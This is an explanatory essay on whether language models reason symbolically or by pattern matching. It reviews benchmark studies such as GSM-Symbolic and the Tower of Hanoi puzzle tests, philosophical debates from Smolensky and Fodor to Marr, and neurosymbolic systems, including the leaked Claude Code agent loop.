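GPT-4 got 59 per cent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and models' accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. To test whether too little training was the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on bigger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions gave the same result, as did continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off, which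 cost about $90,000.

Several findings pointed to pattern matching. GPT-3 tended to be right on problems whose partial calculations had appeared in its training data. The models also learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, which doesn't require the whole multiplication. Of the correct answers to multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training problems, 82.3 per cent had at least one mistake in the steps.

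Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why these models should fail on long problems. If each step has an independent probability ε of being wrong, and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of getting all n steps right is about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

The argument is valid, but it applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't check for them, including a tired person doing long division, so it isn't specific to pattern matching. The training experiment is better evidence for the critics. A child who has learned long multiplication with three-digit numbers can do it with four-digit ones, more slowly and with more mistakes, whereas GPT-3 couldn't.

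### Names, numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. It is so widely used that some of its test questions may have ended up in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times.

In harder versions they added clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. With two more clauses, for a lower rate after 25 minutes and a 25 per cent discount on bills above $10, the answer is $18. In another version, they added a clause that looks relevant but changes nothing. These are the percentages that four of the 25 models got right:

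| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gave current prices and mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data, where a detail like this usually calls for a calculation.

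The prediction about names and numbers has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drop from the original problems to the altered ones is not significant under a statistical test that some other researchers prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a re-evaluation of 20 models, only eight of which showed a significant drop. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

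The drops caused by irrelevant clauses, however, are far too large to be noise, at 19 to 65 points in the table. But some of these problems are unfair. One asks how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people would read the question that way too. The weakness also seems to have become less common. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, and irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

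Changing the layout of a problem can still make language models less accurate. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, including writing it vertically. Average accuracy fell by 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B and 47 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both with public weights. Most commercial models did much better, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent.

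It is hard to say whether these are failures of reasoning. A person would read vertical text slowly and then solve the problem as usual. But vertical text breaks a language model's usual tokens into unfamiliar fragments, so the model's errors may come from misreading the problem.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Another Apple group, with several of the same members, published the best-known test of the prediction about longer problems in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

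In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using one spare peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The rule is the same for any number of disks, so researchers can lengthen the solution without complicating the rule.

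Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most were well short of their length limit. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle.

Claude could produce the 31 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes only 11 moves. In River Crossing, the pairs have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that Claude failed because solutions to River Crossing are rarer on the web.

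*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, attributed the models' failures to the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on unsolvable puzzles. Long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves might also exceed the output limit, and one model had written that it would stop early to keep its answer short. Lawsen then asked several models to solve the 15-disk puzzle by writing a short program instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, though he couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result.

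Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and, in a revised version, dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But the output limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. They didn't accept the argument about code, saying that a teacher who sets integrals to do by hand already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

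In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it got 100 pairs across in a boat for four people, which takes up to 200 moves. It did much worse with four or five pairs when the boat held only three.

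The 100-pair result is not very surprising, because a boat with four seats allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat, so no actor is ever without their own agent. With three seats the solver has to plan ahead. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs. Lawsen made the same point about Hanoi, where each move is easy to work out.

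The programs for 15 disks are weaker evidence of reasoning than Lawsen suggested, because writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. Still, the experiment distinguishes knowing a rule from applying it hundreds of times without error.

### Slips or collapse?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think that the supposed collapse of reasoning is an accumulation of small slips. At each step of a repetitive task, attention should pick out a few relevant tokens, but it also lets in a little of the irrelevant ones. These errors add up over a long text until the model chooses a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is the rate of noise, r, and the other is the number of different directions in which an answer can go wrong. If there are two such directions, the formula becomes

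accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at length 10, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 1 per cent at 1,000. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model's method has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included the Tower of Hanoi, along with the list problem and multiplication from Dziri and colleagues. The formula fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt told the model which procedure to follow. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

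A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the fit alone doesn't show that noisy attention is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli got more convincing evidence by prompting Gemini Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit has a label for its place. With the labels, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini Pro did without them. This suggests that the models can multiply but mix up which digit goes where. An ordinary program avoids this error because it stores each digit at its own address.

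If the mistakes are slips, ordinary error correction should remove them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a fresh call to a language model for each move, with only the information needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and threw out badly formatted answers.

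If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the wrong answer with probability about ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives one wrong move in about 970,000, so the full solution would probably contain a mistake. A lead of four gives one in about 96 million, and a 99 per cent chance of a solution with no mistakes.

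Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this. So a steady error rate doesn't limit the length of a task, contrary to what the argument about (1 − ε)ⁿ might suggest. But people had decided how to split the puzzle into steps, and an ordinary program passed the position from one call to the next. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a million steps reliably if something else organises them.

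### Practice with checked answers

The reasoning models in these tests had extra training through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below.

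Reasoning models learn partly from solutions they wrote themselves, so nobody has to supply the working, and the patterns available to them are no longer only those in human text. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Given the same number of tokens, the reasoning versions did no better than the others on the easiest puzzles and clearly better on medium ones, but both kinds failed on the hardest.

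It is less clear whether such training teaches skills that a model can combine freely. In September 2026, He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using simple operations on stored data. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, because positions count from zero. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

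He and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters for the same number of training steps, one on single operations and the other on combined tasks. The first improved at single operations but hardly at all at combining them, while the second improved at both. A harder task required the model to build several partial results separately and merge them later. The copy trained on single operations was almost perfect at each step, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer. The other copy did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply.

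A symbolic program that can insert and delete can do both in any order without further training, but the trained models also had to learn to combine the operations. He and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding errors and partly to coverage, since a model trained on single steps never encounters the intermediate states of a long task. The tests with invented languages showed the same dependence on coverage.

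Reinforcement learning did help with problems longer than those used in training. All the copies were trained on problems of length 5 to 10, and He and colleagues tested them on lengths up to 30. A model trained to copy correct written solutions did well at the lengths it was trained on but got much worse beyond them, while one trained by reinforcement learning held up better. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

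### New mathematics

In 2026 language models began to settle famous open problems, whose answers could not have been in their training data. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its slopes, is a constant other than zero. Mathematicians had neither proved this nor found an exception.

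A general-purpose language model then found an exception short enough to fit in a tweet. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Another general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

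These results refute the claim that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data. The gold-medal proofs at the 2025 olympiad are evidence against the claim that models can't reason through many dependent steps, because one false step can ruin a proof. The models probably combined known methods in new ways, but critics since Fodor and Pylyshyn have said that networks can't do that reliably. And the claim that models only interpolate no longer predicts anything if "similar to the training data" covers an exception that mathematicians had missed for almost 90 years.

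The Jacobian and unit distance results do not refute the claim that models are unreliable. The companies have not fully explained how the models reached the results, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed. The number of failures matters little in mathematics, because a model that fails 99 times and succeeds once can still settle a conjecture if somebody can check the successful attempt.

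### Whose mistakes?

People are unreliable at mathematics too. The Jacobian conjecture had a long history of flawed proofs by professional mathematicians before a counterexample was found. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes mathematics classes its author taught as an undergraduate, in which even good students often struggled to apply what they already knew to a new area such as calculus. The essay argues that experts wouldn't make so many mistakes if human reasoning ran on formal rules. On this view, mathematicians and language models both search by intuition and check the results with effort.

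This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every mistake as proof that a model isn't reasoning. But models and people don't always make mistakes in the same places. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, yet the models they tested did worse on it. One likely reason is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A person who could make that many correct moves with ten disks would not normally fail so early with twelve.

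Recent models still perform unevenly, especially on long tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated research, such as finding fake coins among many batches or working out hidden laws in which later answers depend on earlier ones. In November 2026 a strong model solved most of the single questions and short tasks, but only 8 of 14 tasks with eight stages, while a reference program solved 13. On trial versions with 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most two out of eight. These samples are small, but the difficulty seems to lie in remembering and planning over many stages, because the model ran the same exhaustive search as the reference program when it had a Python tool and a description of the possible answers.

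## Do networks have symbols, or only approximate them?

A network that multiplies correctly nine times out of ten may be following the rule that children learn at school and making occasional mistakes. It may instead be doing something that matches the rule only in ordinary cases. Or the rule may not help explain what the network does. People hold the same three views about the brain, which is also a network.

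| Position | The symbolic description is | Mistakes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact implementation | true | Random slips, more of them in longer problems |
| Approximation | nearly true in good conditions | Slips, plus mistakes that depend on training and content |
| Elimination | false | Mistakes that depend on training and content, with no rule behind them |

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) offered connectionists a role for networks as exact implementations of symbolic systems. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that the two correspond only approximately. He compared symbolic theories of the mind to classical mechanics and network theories to quantum mechanics.

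Smolensky wanted a theory of networks to show when symbolic descriptions are accurate and why, as quantum mechanics does for Newton's laws. Newton's laws accurately predict the path of a thrown ball but fail for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics handles both, and also explains where Newton's laws stop working. A moving object has a wavelength, and Newton's laws are reliable only at scales much larger than that. A thrown ball's wavelength is far smaller than an atomic nucleus, but an electron moving at a million metres per second has a wavelength wider than an atom. Smolensky expected the symbolic description to fit well when people consciously follow a rule and only roughly when they rely on intuition.

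### A network that seems to obey Ohm's law

Smolensky and a colleague had built a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units recorded whether each quantity went up, went down or stayed the same. Each of the others stood for one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow, and no single unit stood for a whole law. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so one allowed combination is that the resistance and voltage rise while the current stays the same.

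Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reached the right answer, as if Ohm's law had been written into it. It made its main decisions in nearly the same order as a rule-based program. With less time, its answers got gradually worse. Given the impossible input that current and resistance had both risen while voltage had fallen, it would settle on the state that broke the fewest constraints. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a strictly logical program could deduce any conclusion from the same input.

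Since the designers chose the connections by hand, the example shows that approximation is a coherent position, but not that trained networks work this way.

### Caloric or planets?

Symbolic theories might instead be like the abandoned theory of caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat. Stich made this comparison in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's paper. Caloric theory was good science for its time, and Sadi Carnot still believed in caloric when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. But physicists got better predictions by treating heat as the motion of molecules, and they concluded that caloric doesn't exist. Stich argued that if networks predict thought better than symbolic theories do, we should conclude that mental symbols don't exist either.

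Stich recognised that a new theory doesn't always abolish the things in the old one. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus didn't show that there are no planets. It depends on whether the new theory contains anything that the old terms could refer to, and Stich thought that networks contain nothing of the kind. Retraining a network to change its answer about one fact alters weights all over the network, and no identifiable group of units represents that fact both before and after.

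It is still fair to say that language models only approximate symbols when they recall facts stored in their weights. Shi found that teaching a model one person's new citizenship damages its answers about other people's. But this description poorly fits how a model handles the sentence it is currently reading. McCoy and colleagues could move an adjective to a new role inside GPT-OSS and predict the response, so such parts are better thought of as real components of the model than as theoretical fictions.

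The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in another commentary on Smolensky's paper, argued from the classical side against the idea that symbolic theories are approximately true of networks. If a network has no structured expressions in it, they argued, a symbolic theory may give the right answers, but its explanation of them is a fantasy. If the network's operations do respect structure, the network simply implements a symbolic system. On this view, there is no middle case in which the symbolic theory is "approximately true".

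Later research has found a case in between. When language models look up pairs in a list, the links between words are real and affect the answer, but the lookup is consistently less precise in the middle of a long list. In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière similarly argued that the 1988 dilemma is false. He said that transformers use attention to combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", which gives them structured representations without discrete symbols, so they are neither unstructured nor mere implementations. His argument is only as strong as the predictions that follow from fuzzy binding, and the loss of precision in the middle of a list can be one of them.

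### Describing the problem and describing the solution

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical thing carries them out. If the problem is 7 × 49, the answer at the computational level is 343. At the algorithmic level, a person might use long multiplication or subtract 7 from 350. The implementation might be a pencil, a brain or a chip.

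Marr also used the example of bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, and the study of feathers, muscles and bones explains how a particular bird flies. Neither explanation replaces the other.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds solve, and that neural networks are increasingly good at describing how minds solve them. For example, someone may reason in line with logic without having logical rules in their head. Logic may describe only the right answers, while the person produces answers by a process that resembles a neural network and sometimes makes mistakes.

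Griffiths and colleagues' main evidence is that networks now do things that once seemed to need symbols. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and most were grammatical. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. If a network and a symbolic system would both behave this way, the behaviour can't be evidence that people have symbols in their heads. This argument is sound, and it puts the burden of proof on those who infer mental symbols from behaviour alone. It doesn't show that people lack symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also leave open the possibility that the networks succeed by implementing a symbolic system.

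They also concede that language models train on trillions of words, whereas people need roughly 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on that little are much less impressive. Two learners that need such different amounts of data may well work differently, even if they end up behaving alike.

Another difficulty concerns the training data. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems generate, including language, computer code and mathematics. This is uncontroversial for code, since programming languages have exact written rules. But ordinary language comes from people, and a believer in mental symbols can ask how speakers' sentences got a symbolic structure if nothing symbolic in the speakers' minds produced it.

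Goodale and Mascarenhas would instead ask why all human minds are systematic. A description at Marr's computational level states the ideal, but it doesn't explain why every mind gets close to it. Griffiths and colleagues can answer that training on symbolic data pushes every learner in the same direction. That answer works only if such training reliably makes learners systematic, and retests of Lake and Baroni's network showed that practice on thousands of tiny symbolic languages could still leave arbitrary gaps in its abilities.

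### The language of thought returns

Other researchers still argue that the steps of thinking are themselves symbolic, and that symbols are not only a way to describe the problem. Fodor's 1975 language-of-thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner code structured like sentences or logical formulas. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) argues that the evidence for this hypothesis has grown stronger since then.

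They describe six properties of such a code. It has discrete parts, so "square" can be dropped from "pink square object" without changing the rest, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. The code also keeps roles separate from what fills them, so John is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved. It applies predicates to things to make statements that are true or false, and it has logical words such as "not" and "or". Its expressions feed automatically into inferences, and its symbols can be abstract, standing for bottles in general without a particular shape. A code doesn't need all six properties, but they should tend to occur together.

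Adults who are talking or solving puzzles could get this structure from the language they speak, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues looked where thought is least like language, including visual perception, the reasoning of infants and animals, and people's quick, automatic judgments. They found signs of the properties in all of these, but accept that the mind may also use images, associations and something like deep networks.

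This directly challenges *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, which holds that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, and that practice with written symbols gives them an internal approximation that still makes mistakes. Smolensky had described how this could work in a network. A beginner recalls a rule in words and follows it step by step. Each attempt adjusts the weights, until the weights produce the answer before the rule comes to mind. This also explains why experts often stop being aware of the rules they learned.

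The account is plausible for algebra but harder to apply to the seven-month-olds who could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", since they had never had lessons. Infants have trouble with the same patterns in musical tones, though, which suggests that their ability isn't fully general either.

Critics of the revival doubt that the six properties describe how people think. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human thinking fits the hypothesis's predictions about discrete parts, separate roles and logical operators poorly, and that the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. Another reply, *Language-of-thought hypothesis: Wrong, but sometimes useful?* (2023), applies Smolensky's position to psychology, treating the inner code as a useful abstraction over processes that don't fully match it.

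### Structure that nobody built in

McCoy and colleagues succeeded in approximating language models' vectors with tensor products. They argue that if systems nobody built to be symbolic learn to use symbolic structure anyway, the structure must be important for intelligent behaviour. The success of neural networks can easily suggest the opposite, that symbolic structure was never needed.

The argument is like inferring that wings matter for flight because birds, bats and insects each evolved them. It is a good argument if the structure turns up widely, but McCoy and colleagues looked for it in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, areas where symbolic theories already did well.

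The linguist Gemma Boleda has had similar second thoughts about her own view. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2026) starts from the observation that language is both regular ("support", "supported") and messy ("go", "went"). Boleda had proposed that language models handle the regular part in a nearly symbolic way and the messy part with distributed patterns. As evidence for this, changing the value of a single unit in one translation system turned a French verb from the past tense to the present.

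Researchers usually pick a familiar idea from grammar and then look for it in the model, so they could miss everything else. Boleda and colleagues instead looked for numbers in the last layer that take extreme values on most inputs. Eight models had between 4 and 38 of these each. In many of the models, they acted as a nearly symbolic switch that favoured very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. The other numbers had to counteract them for the model to produce a rarer word. In unfinished work that traces which parts of a model contribute to each prediction, the group has found little sign that nearly symbolic processing is common.

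### What the mistakes show

The three positions disagree most clearly about errors. A shift cipher makes a good test because it moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". A short program decodes all 25 shifts perfectly.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested language models on shift ciphers, using every possible shift. The prompt named the shift and gave an example, but the models scored noticeably above zero only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are also the most common in text. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13. A model that had the general rule and made random slips would do about as well with 2 as with 1 or 3. It would probably do worst with 13, since that is the farthest a letter can move in either direction.

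Models do better when they write out the steps, but *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) still found signs of both kinds of error. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, as it would with random slips. It also depended on how common the shift was and how probable the answer was.

Training a model to reason doesn't remove its sensitivity to how probable the answer is. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, decoded 92 per cent of messages when the answer was very probable text and 47 per cent when it was very improbable, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Probability also affected o1's accuracy at decoding Pig Latin, swapping words and reversing lists, and o1 tended to use more tokens on improbable answers. The task is the same whatever the message, so an exact implementation would show no such differences.

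A defender of exact implementation can explain this. Suppose a model decodes a word imperfectly, and the evidence favours the right word over a rival by 10 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common in that context, a sensible system weighing both facts will prefer the rival by 10 to 1. Readers do something similar when they overlook a misprint. So a model could apply an exact rule to each letter and then spoil the result by correcting it towards likely text. Vegner and colleagues argue more generally that one unsystematic component can hide the systematic work of another, and that we can tell whether this has happened only by looking inside the model.

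Changing the training data gives a clearer test. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's retest, Lake and Baroni's network did worse on longer repetitions. Errors could have accumulated over the extra steps, but longer repetitions were also rarer in training. New networks trained on three and five repetitions couldn't reliably handle four. Accumulated errors can't explain that, because four repetitions take fewer steps than five.

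Slips seem to matter more in long, repetitive tasks, where Raju and Netrapalli's formula for accumulating noise fitted well. A model can evidently make both kinds of mistake, which is evidence against describing the whole system as an exact implementation.

Approximation and elimination both predict mistakes that depend on content, so a better way to tell them apart is to check whether the rule still predicts anything when the content is unfamiliar. For the 2023 models that answered directly, the general rule for shift ciphers predicted almost nothing outside three common shifts, so elimination described them better. For o1, the rule predicted a good deal, since o1 correctly decoded nearly half of the improbable messages, which it could not have done by guessing.

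People would fail a test for exact implementation too. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid, as in the example of the roses. Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to compare people and models on tasks unlike anything in the models' training data, looking at which mistakes each makes, how long people take, how sure they are and what they can put into words.

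## Does the success of AI with code and proof checkers vindicate symbolic AI?

Whatever a neural network's internal workings, an engineer can connect it to an ordinary program designed to manipulate symbols. A language model can write code for a computer to run, or a proof for a proof checker to verify line by line. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic systems. Gary Marcus, who argued in 1998 that the mind must perform operations over variables, thinks their success proves him right.

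### Six ways to join a network to symbols

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted these systems by how their parts fit together. These are his six types in plain words:

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and gives out symbols, with only numbers in between | A translation system |
| A symbolic program runs the process and calls a network | AlphaGo, which searches through Go moves and uses a network to pick out the promising ones |
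| A network turns raw input into symbols for a program to process | A network lists the objects in a photo, and a program counts the red ones |
| Symbolic knowledge goes into the training examples | A network learns calculus from problems that an algebra program solved |
| Logical rules shape the network's structure or training | Training penalises any output that makes a person their own parent |
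| A network runs the process and calls a symbolic program | A language model that uses a calculator |

The first type is ordinary deep learning on text, so by Kautz's scheme even a plain language model is on the list.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, has the design closest to AlphaGo's. It proves geometry theorems by alternating between a language model and a logic engine, a program that applies geometry rules written by people. DeepMind illustrated it with a proof that a triangle ABC in which AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

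1. The engine applies its rules to the fact that AB = AC. Nothing useful follows.
2. The language model proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine adds the fact that BD = DC. There are now two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, which also share the side AD.
4. All three sides match, so the engine concludes that the two triangles are congruent. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

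If the engine had still been stuck, the model would have proposed another point. Only the model can suggest constructions, because infinitely many points could be added to a figure and the engine has no rule for choosing among them. The model learned which points help by training on about 100 million theorems, with no human proofs. DeepMind generated these theorems by running the engine on random figures.

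DeepMind tested several versions on 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Logic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules for choosing constructions | 18 |
| Engine with the trained language model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 problems. The engine alone could solve almost half the problems, and adding the trained network helped more than adding rules that people wrote for the same job.

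### Marcus's case

Marcus was already calling for a combination of deep learning and symbols in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), when the position was unpopular. According to his later Noema essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun called Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrids "mostly wrong". Hinton compared working on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines when electric ones were obviously better.

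In December 2019, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems and disagreed over terminology and history. Two months later, Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) set out four steps towards reliable AI, starting with a hybrid architecture, followed by large-scale knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

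Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) used a contest at the computer game NetHack as evidence. The game's dungeon is different every time, so memorising it does not help. The best purely symbolic entry beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. The result was a fair example of the weakness that the tests of new combinations had found, though it showed only what networks could do in 2021.

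Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, added newer successes, including AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system in which a language model guides a search for proofs in the formal language Lean. They also pointed out that a language model might get the distance from Chicago to Tokyo wrong, but one connected to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha can look it up. They concluded that a logic solver separate from the language model is unavoidable, because reasoning has to hold up when names and symbols change. They have good evidence that language models were unreliable at this in 2025, but it doesn't show that only a separate solver could fix the problem.

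On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its language model Claude read files, edit them and run commands (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Within weeks, Marcus made his boldest claim, declaring in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak vindicated him. He wrote that at the centre of Claude Code was a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts. It was largely one big set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He added that any system that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of its work.

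### What the leaked program does

The 3,167 lines are real, but "kernel" is the wrong word for them. According to Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, they are one badly organised function that handles interruptions, usage limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins and much else. Two other analyses of the leak, *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* (0xlumos), place the central loop in a different file, query.ts. According to 0xlumos, both interactive and unattended sessions go through it.

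The loop is simple. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to find out why a shop's till adds up bills wrongly. The program sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model calls a tool to read a file, and the program reads the file and adds its text to the conversation. The model then calls tools to change one line and run the tests. If a test fails, the program passes back the error message and the model tries something else. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a complete version of such a loop in 18 lines of code.

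So the network decides what to do next. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found this arrangement in most of the coding agents it classified. In a few, such as Agentless, the program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. The program in Claude Code still makes some decisions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) found that it lets the model read several files at once but carries out edits one at a time, so that they can't interfere with one another.

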